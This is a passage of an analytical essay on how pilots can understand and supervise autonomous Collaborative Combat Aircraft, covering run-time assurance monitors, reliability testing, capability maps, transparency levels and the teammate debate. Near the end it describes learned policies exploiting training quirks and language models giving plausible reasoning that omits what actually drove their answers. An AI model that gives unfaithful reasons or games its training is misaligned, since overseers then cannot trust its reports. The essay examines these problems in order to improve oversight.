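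Transparency also played a part. Two arrowheads appear at the sides of the pilot's head-up display when the system detects a possible collision, then move towards each other and meet at the moment it takes over. The test pilots said this helped them anticipate the system. The arrowheads mostly provide predictability, though, because they show the pilot when the aircraft will act but not how the software compares its path with the terrain.

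Pilots disagreed about even this simple cue. Some liked being able to pull up themselves before the system did. Others feared pilots would use the arrowheads to see how close to the ground they could get, and one said he had been more comfortable flying lower with Auto-GCAS. Ho and colleagues also found that the cue could change how operational pilots fly. Pilots in developmental testing typically wanted the cue off by default, while those in operational testing wanted it on.

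Auto-GCAS partly supports the position. Pilots who had resisted a system that takes control from them came to accept it because it did not intervene when it wasn't needed and worked when it was. But it has one purpose and one manoeuvre, and its rule is to pull up just before it would be too late. A pilot who knows that rule can predict the system and also knows why it acts, so its success cannot show that predictability is enough without understanding. With a learned policy that has many possible actions, a pilot could predict what the system will do without knowing why.

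### Limiting a controller without understanding it

Auto-GCAS can still help the defenders as a model for supervising software that nobody understands. *Responsible (use of) AI* (Lyons, Hobbs et al., 2023) uses it as an example of run-time assurance, in which a separate, simpler monitor overrides a complex controller that is about to break a safety limit. In the F-16, the complex controller is the human pilot. Auto-GCAS works without any information about what the pilot is thinking, because it only checks whether the aircraft can still avoid the ground.

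Engineers could replace the pilot with a learned policy. Suppose a CCA must stay inside its patrol area, and its backup manoeuvre is a level 3-G turn away from the boundary followed by a holding circle well inside the area. Several times a second, the system would take these steps.

1. The learned policy proposes a command, such as a turn to the left.
2. The monitor calculates where the aircraft would be a moment later if it obeyed.
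3. From that point, it calculates whether the backup manoeuvre would still keep the aircraft inside the area.
4. If so, the command goes through unchanged. If not, the monitor discards it and flies the backup manoeuvre.

At 250 metres per second, a 3-G turn has a radius of about 2.25 kilometres, so an aircraft flying straight at the boundary needs at least that much room to turn parallel to it. The monitor would take over from the policy when the next command would leave less than that distance plus a margin for wind and position errors.

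This guarantees that an aircraft starting from a place where the backup works will always have a safe option, whatever the policy's parameters θ are. Every step either leaves it in another such place or puts it on the backup manoeuvre. Engineers can check the monitor and the backup thoroughly because both are simple, and the pilot can learn them as F-16 pilots learned Auto-GCAS.

The guarantee depends on accurate inputs. If the map still shows the closed corner as open, the monitor will let the aircraft fly into it. If the sensors place the aircraft a kilometre from its true position, the calculation will be wrong by a kilometre. A cautious monitor would also interrupt useful manoeuvres, which is the nuisance problem described earlier.

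Run-time assurance also protects only the limits that engineers can write down. They can define the edge of an area precisely, but they would struggle to define a bad tactical decision. A CCA could stay inside its boundary throughout a patrol while looking in the wrong direction. Lyons, Hobbs and colleagues make a similar point about ethical rules and warn against treating the method as a panacea. They also think that users should understand the monitor and have a basic understanding of the AI it limits. A pilot would therefore still need to know something about how the machine works, even without following the policy's calculations.

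### How much a clean record proves

For everything that the monitor does not cover, the defenders rely on testing. Suppose a CCA flies n sorties under the same conditions without a failure, and the outcome of one sortie does not affect the next. If the true chance of failure per sortie is p, the chance of n clean sorties in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a record this good would occur only 5% of the time:

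(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Showing with 95% confidence that failures occur in fewer than 1% of sorties takes about 299 sorties without a failure (n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99). Showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 2,995. When the failure rate is small, the upper bound after n clean sorties is close to 3/n, which a pilot can work out in her head. After 30 clean sorties, she can rule out only failure rates above roughly 10%.

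A pilot who flew with the same CCA twice a week would need almost three years to fly 299 sorties and nearly 29 years to fly 2,995. A single failure would raise the first requirement to about 473. A 1% failure rate is also not especially low for someone who commands several aircraft, because with four CCAs that each fail independently in 1% of sorties, at least one will fail on about 4% of missions.

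Software has an advantage over human wingmen here because sorties flown by all copies of the same version count toward one record. If 150 aircraft each flew 20 clean sorties, they would have 3,000 between them, enough for the stricter bound. The sorties would have to be varied, though, because testers would learn much less than the formula implies from twenty flights over the same range in the same weather.

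### Where the record stops applying

The calculation assumes that future sorties resemble the tested ones. Suppose all 299 clean sorties took place in rectangular patrol areas, but a tenth of combat sorties involve irregular areas. Given the test results, the failure rate could be as high as 1% in rectangular areas and, because no irregular areas were tested, as high as 100% in those. The upper bound on the overall rate is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or 10.9%. The true rate is probably much lower, but the 299 sorties cannot show that.

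An enemy makes rare flaws more dangerous. A flaw that appears in one situation in a thousand will rarely show up in random testing, but an opponent who discovers it can create that situation every time. Consistent behaviour also helps the opponent directly, because if a CCA always cuts the same corner, the enemy can wait for it there.

Updates cause a different problem because, strictly speaking, each new version has no track record. Helfrich told the panel that he needs to be able to update the mission software overnight or even between sorties. When engineers edit one written rule, they can sometimes argue that the rest of the program is unaffected, so most of the old evidence still counts. That is harder to argue for a learned policy, because retraining can change numbers throughout θ.

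Defenders reply that the Air Force should keep the tasks narrow and repeat the tests. If the software may patrol only in areas of certain shapes, at certain heights and against certain threats, testers can sample those conditions well, and can do much of it in simulation, as the CCA programme already does. Helfrich said his team demonstrates a behaviour thousands of times in simulation before flying it, and that the software then did what they expected in the air. With 300 simulators running in parallel, 2,995 one-hour missions would take about ten hours, so testers could check a new version overnight. Defenders could also fairly point out that squadrons don't require 299 perfect sorties from a new human wingman.

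This is a good reply for routine tasks, and it may be enough for many of them when combined with run-time assurance. It is weaker for air combat, because a simulator can include only the enemy tactics its designers thought of. The programme's simulations also record the software's commands and many of the inputs behind them. Pilots use these records in virtual debriefs to understand why the software acted as it did and to decide whether it needs changing. The testing that is supposed to let pilots do without the software's reasons in flight therefore depends partly on examining those reasons beforehand.

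Narrow limits also make the aircraft less useful, because the pilot has to do the work herself or go without the aircraft in every situation that the Air Force rules out. The limits protect her only if she knows what they are. If a corner of the patrol area closes, for example, she needs to know whether the software's clean record includes areas of the remaining shape.

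## The case for knowing what the system can and cannot do

A pilot who asks whether the software's track record includes oddly shaped patrol areas wants capability transparency. People who prioritize this kind of transparency want her to know where the software works, where it tends to fail and how it indicates uncertainty, so that she can decide when to step in. They do not expect her to follow the computation.

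Search, the CCA test pilot, came to this view through flying. He writes that one keystroke changed his job from pilot to something like a dog handler. A test pilot's instinct is to stop a machine that does something surprising, and he was right to override the wrong turn on the autonomy core's first live flight. He also had an expert on call, which combat pilots will not have. But the Air Force pays for an agent because it can find solutions the operator did not anticipate, so he expects some surprises to be correct. He thinks that if operators reject whatever they don't understand, the service will end up with just another drone.

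Current procedures give pilots little help in judging whether an aircraft's unexpected behavior is sound or a fault. When a traditional uncrewed aircraft loses contact with its pilot, it follows a fixed set of preapproved actions, and anything else is a malfunction. Search has reviewed the three draft volumes of the CCA operating manual and says there is still no guidance to help operators judge whether a surprising agent is "smart or broken".

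### Tasks that are hard for the agent

The manual he proposes would apply to agents on any aircraft and rate each task by how hard it is for the agent. A pilot's own sense of difficulty is a poor guide to the agent's difficulty. Someone who has flown close air support in an F-16 for 20 years might struggle with the B-2's stealth mission, but an agent has no concept of either mission. It only turns inputs, such as the position of a boundary, into outputs. An agent trained for close air support in a rectangular area may adapt to a strike mission more easily than to close air support in an area of another shape. The manual would therefore cover tasks such as staying inside a boundary or timing a weapon release.

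Search wants simulators to produce a heatmap of the agent's reliability for each task. Operators would compare the inputs they expect that day with those the agent trained on, and allow for sensors giving worse data in combat. He warns that a bug in the latest update could cause an error even after ten thousand years of perfect training data.

He also counts the operator's attention as one of the agent's inputs. Someone supervising patrols in fixed areas could perhaps handle hundreds of aircraft, while a fighter pilot flying at top speed to intercept an enemy might have time for only one command every five minutes. The manual should rate a task as harder when it needs more commands than the operator has time to give, so the same patrol could be rated easy under a tanker crew and hard under a fighter pilot.

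### Why one success rate is not enough

An invented example shows what such a map would add. Suppose 90% of a CCA's tasks are familiar to the software, which succeeds in 99% of them, and the other 10% are unfamiliar, with a success rate of 59%. The average is

0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59% = 95%

In 1,000 tasks, the software fails 9 times in the 900 familiar ones and 41 times in the 100 unfamiliar ones. The average failure rate of 5% overstates the risk in familiar tasks, where the rate is 1%, and greatly understates it in unfamiliar tasks, where the rate is 41% and the pilot most needs to step in.

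Suppose that the software succeeds in 95% of 1,000 tasks and that the pilot succeeds in 90% of the tasks she takes over. If she knows only the software's average, she should never take over, and there will be 50 failures. If she can recognise the 100 unfamiliar tasks and takes over only those, there will be 19 failures (9 in familiar tasks and 10 in the ones she handles herself). She can prevent the other 31 without knowing how the software works.

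The best choice also depends on how busy the pilot is, as Search argues. If her own success rate drops to 50% in the middle of an intercept, she should leave even the unfamiliar tasks to the software, which still succeeds at 59% of them.

The map can also help her interpret a surprise. Suppose that a tenth of the software's correct actions surprise her, and four-fifths of its failures do. In 1,000 familiar tasks, she would see 99 surprising correct actions and 8 surprising failures, so a surprising turn would be wrong only about 7% of the time. In 1,000 unfamiliar tasks, she would see 59 surprising correct actions and 328 surprising failures, so a surprising turn would be wrong about 85% of the time. She should probably wait and watch a surprising turn in a familiar task, and stop one in an unfamiliar task unless waiting is clearly safe.

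The average success rate also changes with the mix of missions. If half the tasks in a war are unfamiliar, the same software succeeds 79% of the time.

### Radar manuals, model cards and humility

Pilots already get information about what their equipment can and cannot do. In the Mitchell Institute's *CCA and Pilots*, a podcast recorded shortly before the first CCA prototype flew, Mike Benitez compared mission autonomy to a radar. The radar's technical manual gives the expected detection range for a target of a certain radar cross-section (how large the target appears to radar) and describes the radar's modes. If the radar is in a degraded mode, the display symbols change. Benitez wants software to come with similar stated limits and evidence for them.

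Benitez, a former F-15E weapons officer, now works for the software vendor Shield AI. He described the company's testing product, Forge, as a way to produce this evidence, so his argument is partly a sales pitch. The "justified confidence" he wants pilots to have is essentially calibrated trust.

The comparison flatters the software, because a radar obeys a known equation. The strength of an echo is proportional to the target's radar cross-section σ and falls with the fourth power of the distance, so the maximum detection range R follows

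R ∝ σ^(1/4)

If a target's radar cross-section shrinks to a sixteenth, the range at which a radar can detect it halves. Engineers can therefore measure a few targets and calculate the rest, at least in simple conditions. Testers have to try a learned policy in both a rectangular area and a triangular one, because no comparable equation links its success in one to its success in the other.

A model card, a short document that comes with a trained model, is the closest thing machine learning has to the radar manual. Lyons and colleagues, in their paper on the responsible use of AI, suggest that the card for a model that learned by trial and error in a simulator could describe how realistic the simulator was, the conditions in which developers trained and evaluated the model, the conditions in which it may be unreliable, and its failure rates. They also propose testing whether users can interpret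 the card well enough to put sensible limits on their use of the model.

Lyons and colleagues argued in 2023 that training data can serve the same purpose as a profession's qualifications. A patient can assume a good deal about an unfamiliar doctor from the training all doctors receive, but would not expect one to repair a car. Likewise, a pilot could ask which kinds of uncertainty the data exposed the software to, and how often the developers update it. There was no standard for documenting such datasets at the time, so two vendors could describe similar software in ways that a squadron would find hard to compare.

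A card cannot warn the pilot in flight that conditions are no longer those it covers. The 2021 article from the U.S. Naval Institute proposes something more active, which it calls AI "humility". Aviators should know what strains the software and also have a "dynamic understanding" of how it will respond to the uncertainty. The response could matter as much as the warning, because an aircraft that cannot determine where the boundary lies might carry on, turn back or request the pilot's input, and she needs to know which.

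DataRobot, a company that sells AI software to businesses, used the term at about the same time. Its blog post *How Humility Can Help Build More Trust in AI* (2021) divides trust into performance, operations and ethics, as the naval article does, and also lists humility under operations. *Delivering Trusted AI with Humility Rules* (2020) describes how humility works in the company's product. The user links a trigger, such as an uncertain prediction or data unlike any the model has seen, to an action for that prediction.

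A CCA could have a rule that makes it circle and ask for instructions if its patrol area has more than four corners. A busy pilot may take 20 seconds to answer, and an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second covers five kilometres in that time, so the holding pattern has to be safe too.

### Whether pilots can keep track of which aircraft to trust

Knowing the limits of each aircraft is useful only if the pilot can judge each one separately. In a 2009 experiment by Keller and Rice, errors by an unreliable automated aid also lowered people's trust in reliable aids, which researchers call the pull-down or contagion effect. A pilot with this bias who saw one CCA make a mistake might stop using three reliable ones.

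Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and four co-authors looked for the effect in experienced fighter pilots. Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, reports that 13 active and retired pilots flew six scenarios in a realistic cockpit simulator. In each scenario, they monitored four CCAs, reported unusual behaviour and then picked one aircraft to strike a ground target. One of the four aircraft was unreliable in four of the scenarios. Each pilot therefore judged 24 aircraft, 20 of which made no errors.

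Mator and Piper's slides, *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, describe the experiment while it was still under way. The error was one aircraft lagging behind in the formation and then correcting itself. After each scenario, pilots identified any aircraft that had made an error and rated the error's severity, their trust and their mental workload on seven-point scales. The researchers also measured trust by which aircraft the pilots chose for the strike. To find out whether differences between the aircraft would stop distrust from spreading, they gave all four the same name, either SNAKE or LION, in some scenarios and used two of each in others.

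The pilots distinguished the unreliable aircraft from the reliable ones. According to Dolan, an unreliable aircraft did not significantly reduce their trust in the others, but it increased their workload. Pilots who trusted an aircraft more reported less workload from it. The different names and suggested capabilities had no significant effect. This surprised Lyons, though he thought the scenario might not have given pilots enough reason to care about them.

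This is encouraging for anyone who wants to give pilots separate information about each aircraft. But with 13 pilots, the researchers could easily have missed a modest pull-down effect, and Lyons called for replication. The task was also fairly easy in one respect, because an air battle manager told pilots about the error over the headset if they did not report it within 20 seconds, as Mator and Piper explain. So the experiment mostly shows what pilots do once they know which aircraft has made a mistake. In combat they would have to notice the mistake themselves, and it may be harder to see than a gap in the formation.

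It is also unclear whether the pilots were right to judge each aircraft separately. Mator and Piper call it ideal for an operator to trust each aid according to its own reliability, because unrelated errors should not affect that trust. If one aircraft lags because of a faulty engine, the pilot has little reason to trust the other three less. But if all four run the same learned policy and one lags because the policy handles a certain wind badly, the others will probably lag in that wind too. The pilot should then trust all of them less in those conditions. She would need reliability information for each software version and situation, as well as for each aircraft.

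The Air Force Research Laboratory has since returned to the effect of similarity. In *Fights On*, Myers (2025) described an experiment on how similarity between autonomous aircraft influences pilots' decisions, but had no results yet.

### Whether anyone can draw the map

Everything so far assumes that testers can find the system's limits, which is a large job for a learned policy. Suppose that ten conditions affect the result, such as the wind, the shape of the area and the number of enemy aircraft, and that each has five levels, giving about 9.8 million combinations. To show a failure rate below 1% in every combination, testers would need 299 runs of each without a failure. If each run is a one-hour mission, 300 simulators running nonstop would need about 1,100 years, or 11 years at a hundred times real speed.

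A coarser map is feasible. Six conditions with three levels each make 729 combinations, which the same simulators could cover in about 30 days at normal speed. But testers would have to group triangles, L-shapes and corridors into one category called "irregular". The software might do well in two of these shapes and badly in the third, and the category's average reliability would hide the difference.

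What pilots know about the system also goes out of date when its software changes. Benitez imagined fleets receiving new software every three or six weeks, so a month of testing might finish just before the next version arrives. Ray O'Mara, a former F-15 pilot and his fellow guest on the Mitchell Institute podcast, pointed out that everyone who flies with the new software must also be taught about it. He used to tour squadrons to explain changes to the F-15's radar, which came at most once a year. Updating too often could make the whole team less effective even if each update improves the aircraft.

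Testers do not have to give every combination equal attention. Benitez said that Forge uses domain randomisation, which means randomly varying the simulated conditions on a large scale, to find rare failures that developers can fix. This is probably a better use of simulators than testing every combination but, like any simulation, it covers only the conditions that somebody thought to vary. O'Mara would start with narrow tasks and widen them step by step, which would keep the first maps small.

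An enemy can make even a good account of what an aircraft can and cannot do unreliable. In *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen*, Hayhurst, Covas-Smith and Harris (2025) give the example of a CCA that detects and jams enemy signals, used against a Chinese military whose strategists aim to "hide the real and inject the false". They argue that commanders cannot gauge how much risk they take when they use such an aircraft. The problem is older than CCAs. They attribute a series of friendly-fire incidents with the Patriot air defence system to excessive trust in its automation, yet say that the Army still assesses the readiness of Patriot units by the state of their equipment.

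Their remedy is a tool that rates the aircraft's data on seven criteria, including security, labelling and accessibility. Commanders might well want this, but most of the criteria concern how the Air Force looks after the data. An aircraft could score well on nearly all of them and still fly badly in an irregular area. The most relevant criterion, which they call data understanding, covers how the aircraft interprets its surroundings, including whether it can detect deception. They admit that standard tests of this would give the enemy a chance to learn how to fool the aircraft.

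### Confidence outside the training conditions

If testers cannot map every condition, the software might fill the gaps by reporting its own confidence. Its reports are calibrated if it succeeds in 90% of the tasks where it reports 90% confidence, and so on for other values. But in the invented example, software that reported 95% confidence before every task would be perfectly calibrated over the whole set without helping the pilot identify the unfamiliar tasks. She also needs the reported confidence to fall when the chance of success falls.

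Testers can check this only where they know the results, and outside the tested conditions they have none to check. The number can even move in the wrong direction. Suppose a simple model decides whether to turn left or right according to x, the distance in kilometres by which one side has more room than the other, and calculates its confidence as

c = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5x))

The model's confidence is 73% at x = 2 and 99.3% at x = 10. If the training data stopped at 2 kilometres, the model is most confident outside the range of that data. It may be right, since more room on one side is usually a good reason to turn that way, but the 99.3% comes from extending a curve past the data. Common kinds of neural network can also give very confident answers far from their training data.

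Another approach is to have a separate program detect unfamiliar conditions. Russell proposes an "observer agent" that would monitor a neural network's internal processing in an autonomous aircraft and infer whether the situation was an expected one. His paper describes a concept for an experiment and has no results. The program's task would be easier because it would not need to judge whether the network's decision was good. But unfamiliar inputs are not always difficult, and the program would miss a successful deception because the inputs would look familiar.

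An imperfect warning can still be useful. Suppose a warning flags 80 of the 100 unfamiliar tasks in the earlier example, and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 familiar ones. If the pilot takes over whenever it appears and still succeeds 90% of the time, there will be about 29 failures per 1,000 tasks, compared with 50 without a warning and 19 with a perfect one. However, more than a third of the warnings will be false alarms, and pilots who resented needless interruptions from a collision-avoidance system might not tolerate that for long.

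### How much of the process a pilot needs

Heather Penney of the Mitchell Institute thinks that pilots should understand how a CCA's control laws work, just as they understand their missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Mitchell Paper Urges USAF to Involve Operators Early*. Hayhurst and colleagues similarly want operators to have a functional understanding of the targeting system. Benitez said that nobody should use a radar without knowing at least some radar theory.

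O'Mara disagreed from experience. He knew the F-15's radar well and flew with people who did not, and "99.98% of the time, it didn't matter". The number was surely a figure of speech, but his point is reasonable. Flying a fighter is already hard, so he would leave the inner workings to specialists. The Air Force did this when it brought electronic warfare officers into F-117 squadrons to plan routes that kept the stealth aircraft hidden from radar.

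He is probably right about the conditions that testers have already covered, where the pilot only has to look up the result. But the specialists need some knowledge of the process to decide which conditions to cover. If nobody had realised that the shape of the airspace affects the software, they would have sorted its record by mission and missed the weakness.

Outside the mapped conditions, the pilot also needs to know a little about how the system works. Suppose the software receives its patrol area as a list of corners, and its developers trained it almost entirely on lists of four. A pilot who knows this can guess that cutting one corner off a rectangle, which leaves a five-sided area, is riskier than making the rectangle much smaller. The map alone might leave both cases blank. An instructor could teach her these facts about inputs and training in a few minutes on the ground, and she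 could use them without seeing how the software weighed one turn against another.

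## The case for a teammate that shares some of its reasoning

An instructor can teach a pilot on the ground how the software receives its patrol area, but not how it will respond to an order nobody has given yet. Supporters of process transparency care most about the moment when the plan changes in the air and the pilot has to work out what the aircraft will do next. They want her to know what the aircraft is trying to achieve and roughly why it chose that approach.

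### How the argument runs

Most versions of this argument start from what people need in order to work together. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) list four requirements in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*. Partners must agree to work together, be able to predict each other, be able to redirect each other, and maintain "common ground", meaning the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share. Applied to a fighter and a CCA, the argument has four steps.

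1. Each partner's plan depends on the other's next move. A pilot who attacks a radar site from the west while a CCA jams it from the east has to know when the jamming will start.
2. Plans change in flight. An unexpected missile battery may force her to come in from the north.
3. What the CCA did under the old plan does not settle what it will do under the new one.
4. So she needs to know something about its goals and reasons, and it needs to know something about hers.

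The third step does most of the work. Suppose that on 50 sorties a CCA has flown ten kilometres to the pilot's left, and that the enemy has always been on the left too. The software may be keeping the CCA between her and the enemy, or it may just be holding its place in the formation. Both goals predict all 50 flights, so by Bayes' rule

odds after the flights = odds before × (1 / 1)

and she is exactly as unsure as she was at the start. Then an enemy appears on the right. If the CCA is guarding her, it will cross to the other side, perhaps through her flight path. If it is holding formation, it will stay where it is.

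Defenders of predictability can fairly answer that testers should also put the enemy on the right and show her the result. That works for every change the testers think of. For changes they don't foresee, one true statement of the goal would help her more than another 50 flights like the first. But the example shows only that she needs to know the goal. If the goal never changes, she can learn it in a briefing, and she doesn't need to know how the software weighed its options.

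The pilot needs to know more than the CCA's goal when she and the CCA have different information. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) warns that when an AI system acts on more information than people have, they may distrust it even though it performs well. If the CCA turns early because it has detected a radar that the fighter cannot, the reason for the turn is also information about the enemy. She would not get that information from the CCA's reliability record, or even from being able to predict the turn.

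Penney (2022), in *Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming*, applies the argument to CCAs, using formations of crewed aircraft as the model. She writes that pilots cannot anticipate these aircraft unless they understand how the aircraft make decisions and why they act. Taken literally, this is too strong, because people anticipate many machines they do not understand, but it is more convincing for a machine that picks its own tactics. Much of what she recommends would also happen on the ground, such as involving pilots in development and giving them tools to plan, rehearse and debrief missions.

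Soldiers already explain their plans before they act. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025) describe two kinds of briefing in the US Army. In a confirmation briefing, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent. In a back briefing, they explain in detail how they will carry out the mission, including their routes and how they will manage risks. When its patrol area changes, a CCA could similarly draw the new boundary and its intended route on the pilot's map before flying the route. If the CCA had registered the wrong corner as closed, the pilot would see the mistake at once.

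How much a pilot needs to know about a CCA depends on how closely the two aircraft work together. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues make this interdependence central to the design of machines that work with people. Penney suggests that some CCAs could act as "missile sinks" that absorb enemy missiles. A pilot needs to know little more about such a CCA than where it is going. But if a CCA is tracking the target for her missile, almost any change in its plans affects her.

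### Whether "teammate" is the right word

The dispute over the word "teammate" is older than CCAs. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces it to two computing pioneers of the early 1960s. J. C. R. Licklider imagined the computer as a colleague that took part in decisions, while Douglas Engelbart wanted tools that extended a person's abilities.

Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, defend the teammate view by comparing an autopilot with a drone wingman. A pilot sets an autopilot's heading much as one picks a floor in a lift, but would probably recoil from a dangerous mission on which a drone replaced a trusted wingman. They think that relying on a wingman calls on social habits that people evolved for hunting and fighting in groups. People may not need these habits with a machine whose actions they can predict precisely. On this account, they start to treat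 a machine as a teammate when they can no longer predict it exactly, because they cannot see what determines its actions and have to think about its goals and abilities instead.

Others think the word "teammate" does harm. Shah (2025), in *Oil and Water*, asks whether it is misguided to see humans and AI as partners. In Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Make the Team?*, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni objects that calling AI a partner treats it as human, when only its answers matter. *What's in a Name?* (2026) notes that use of the term has outpaced the evidence about it. Ordinary users seem divided too. In a survey that Lyons and colleagues describe, about a third of workers considered the intelligent technology they used a teammate.

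Etzioni's point suits a machine that gives advice, because a person can check the advice before acting on it. It suits a CCA less well, because the pilot sees the CCA's decision only once the aircraft has begun to turn.

*Tools or Teammates?* (2023), a post in a professional forum, reports that some researchers think machines lack the mental models and self-awareness that a teammate needs. Others reply that search-and-rescue dogs are teammates even though they lack human cognitive abilities. But a dog cannot give its reasons, and the National Academies use human-animal teams as an example of where explanations may be neither necessary nor possible. Search compared supervising a CCA to handling a dog, and a handler learns from experience what her dog does and when to rely on it. So someone could call a CCA a teammate and still see no need for it to explain itself.

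Most of the argument still holds if a CCA is only a tool, because the pilot still depends on the moves it chooses and the plan can still change. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) name two features that designers must build in from the beginning. Users need to see what the automation is doing and will do next, and they need to be able to redirect it easily, both of which are possible without the machine having a mind.

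The idea that partners owe each other something does not carry over to a CCA. Klein and colleagues say that anyone who leaves a joint activity must signal it to the others, as drivers do when they turn on their hazard lights because they can no longer follow the rules of the road. Engineers can design a CCA to send such a signal without supposing that it has made a promise. In 2004, Klein and colleagues thought that no machine then in prospect could fully enter into an agreement with its partners, and they compared future machines to a young child or a novice.

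*Beyond the tool vs. teammate debate* proposes "sidekick" as a third option, for systems that do some of the work themselves and help people do theirs. Collins Aerospace uses the same name for its mission software. The term may describe a CCA better than "tool" or "teammate", but it doesn't help a designer decide what to put on the pilot's screen.

### Three levels of transparency

The best-known attempt to specify what goes on the screen is *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), from the US Army Research Laboratory. It defines transparency as an interface's ability to help an operator understand a machine's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. The structure of its model comes from situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next.

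Level 1 covers the machine's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. Level 2 covers the reasoning behind those actions, along with the constraints and opportunities the machine considered. Level 3 covers what the machine expects to happen, including the consequences, the likelihood of success or failure, and any uncertainty in the forecast.

Suppose a CCA is flying north along the eastern side of its patrol area when a closure slices off the north-eastern corner at 45 degrees. Ten kilometres before the new edge begins, the aircraft turns left and flies parallel to it, about seven kilometres inside. If it rejoins the northern side ten kilometres beyond the closure, this route is about six kilometres shorter than following the edge, which saves 23 seconds a lap at 250 metres per second. The three messages might read:

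- **Level 1:** "Closure received. Patrolling the remaining area. Turning left to 315 degrees."
- **Level 2:** "Aim is to search as much area as possible each hour. Following the new edge would take 23 seconds longer. Must stay inside the boundary."
- **Level 3:** "Expect to pass 6 to 8 kilometres inside the new edge. Wind data for this leg is old."

The first message rules out the most worrying explanation for the early turn, that the aircraft never received word of the closure. According to the third, the aircraft will stay inside the boundary. If the pilot only has to decide whether to stop the turn, these two messages are probably enough. Chen and colleagues, who devised the model, say that its levels do not build on each other and that someone short of time may need only levels 1 and 3, which leave out the reasons.

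Level 2 is more useful when the pilot wants the aircraft to do something else. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) extends the model to communication in both directions. In its example, a machine bases a plan on three constraints, and the operator knows from intelligence reports that one of them is unimportant. The operator can tell the machine to ignore that constraint, but might not think to do so without seeing its reasoning.

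On the patrol, the pilot may have learned that intruders are likely to come along the new edge. She would then want the CCA to stay close to that edge rather than save 23 seconds, and the level 2 message shows her which priority to change. Without the message, she could order a new heading, but the aircraft might take the short cut again on the next lap.

The model covers more than process transparency. Level 1 mostly reports the machine's status and predicts its next move. Level 3 is close to capability transparency for a single occasion, and Chen and colleagues include the machine's reliability and past performance in it. They do not expect transparency to make people trust machines more. If a system is unreliable, learning more about it should lower the operator's trust.

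Graphics can convey much of this information without sentences. Chen and colleagues describe a map that shows a proposed route as a dashed line, which becomes solid when the operator confirms it. Another display divides the fuel supply into blocks, so that the operator can see whether a new plan would take it below a red line. For uncertainty, they suggest graphics and ranges, because people misread extreme probabilities. An increase from 95% to 99% looks slight, but it raises the odds of success from 19:1 to 99:1.

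They also recommend that military displays show the chance of success instead of the chance of failure, because people respond differently to losses. This may not suit a pilot who is deciding whether to intervene. She could easily overlook a drop in success from 99% to 95%, which means five times as many failures.

### Sharing reasons without exposing the network

The three messages would give the pilot the goal, a constraint and a comparison of two routes, in roughly the terms she would use to give an order. They would not show her the inside of a neural network, so they should suit pilots who doubt that they could follow a machine's processing.

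How hard these messages are to produce depends on how engineers built the software. Some planning programs list possible routes, score each one and pick the best. The reason for the short cut is then in the scores, and a display can report it. Chen and colleagues seem to have had this kind of software in mind, since they base level 2 displays on a process of reasoning from constraints. A learned policy may have no list of routes, and so no scores to report.

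Designers can combine an explicit planner that chooses the route with a learned policy that flies it. The pilot would see why the planner chose a short cut but not how the policy banked the aircraft, which she would probably not need to know.

Even an accurate reason takes time to read. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* (Midwood, 2026) suggests that in combat a recommendation, rationale, confidence and next action may be more useful than an exhaustive explanation. On the patrol, the message might be "Recommend short cut. Searches more area per hour. High confidence. Turning left in ten seconds."

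At four words a second, a fairly normal reading speed, the pilot would need almost 14 seconds to read the three earlier messages, and the CCA would cover more than three kilometres in that time. This message would take about four seconds to read, and the CCA would cover less than one kilometre.

The short message leaves out the predicted outcome, that the aircraft will stay inside the boundary, but keeps the rationale, which Chen and colleagues thought a hurried operator might do without. The difference may come from the kind of system. Midwood, of Defence Research and Development Canada, was describing software that recommends options to a fighter pilot and helps coordinate other aircraft. A pilot who can reject a recommendation has a use for the reason behind it. When a CCA is already turning, the pilot may care more about where it will end up.

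The four-part message is a proposal that takes up one sentence in a paper mainly about monitoring the pilot's physical and mental state. Midwood presents the whole framework as a research agenda that still needs testing. One of its propositions is that including the system's confidence in explanations will help pilots rely on the system appropriately. Midwood wants experiments on this to measure whether pilots' trust is well calibrated, not only how much they trust the system.

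### Plausible reasons that are false

All of this assumes that the reason on the screen caused the behaviour. Researchers call such an explanation faithful. If the reason was only a program's guess that the aircraft turned to search more area, the pilot might change a priority that had nothing to do with the turn.

Learned policies sometimes behave in ways that people can easily misinterpret. Lyons and colleagues mention a Pac-Man program that could ignore nearby food and move towards a hostile ghost. In another game, spacecraft learned to spin as they flew, possibly because the game checked for collisions only at the centre of each ship. The spinning did not stop the craft from cooperating with a human partner, so behaviour that makes no sense to people can still be harmless. But someone watching could easily have thought the craft were trying to dodge enemy fire, a reasonable explanation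 that may have missed the real cause, a quirk of the training.

Language models, which the CCA programme may use in debriefs, have a similar weakness. Researchers can test for it by adding a hint to a question, confirming that the hint changes the model's answer, and checking whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint. Often the reasoning reads well but leaves the hint out.

A false reason can be worse than no reason. In the invented example from the previous section, a surprising turn in an unfamiliar task was wrong about 85% of the time. If the software's reasons sound equally convincing for good and bad turns, the pilot can't use them to tell which turns are wrong, and a surprising turn with a convincing reason is still wrong about 85% of the time. Suppose the reasons sound convincing for 90% of the correct surprising turns and 60% of the wrong ones. Among 387 surprising turns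 (59 correct and 328 wrong), about 53 correct turns and 197 wrong ones would come with a convincing reason, so a surprising turn with a convincing reason would still be wrong about 79% of the time.

People may respond to reasons much more strongly than that. Lyons and colleagues cite an experiment in which compliance doubled when participants saw why a route planner recommended redirecting a drone. If the pilot accepts most turns that come with a convincing reason, she will allow many that she would otherwise have stopped.

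### What engineers can recover from a learned policy

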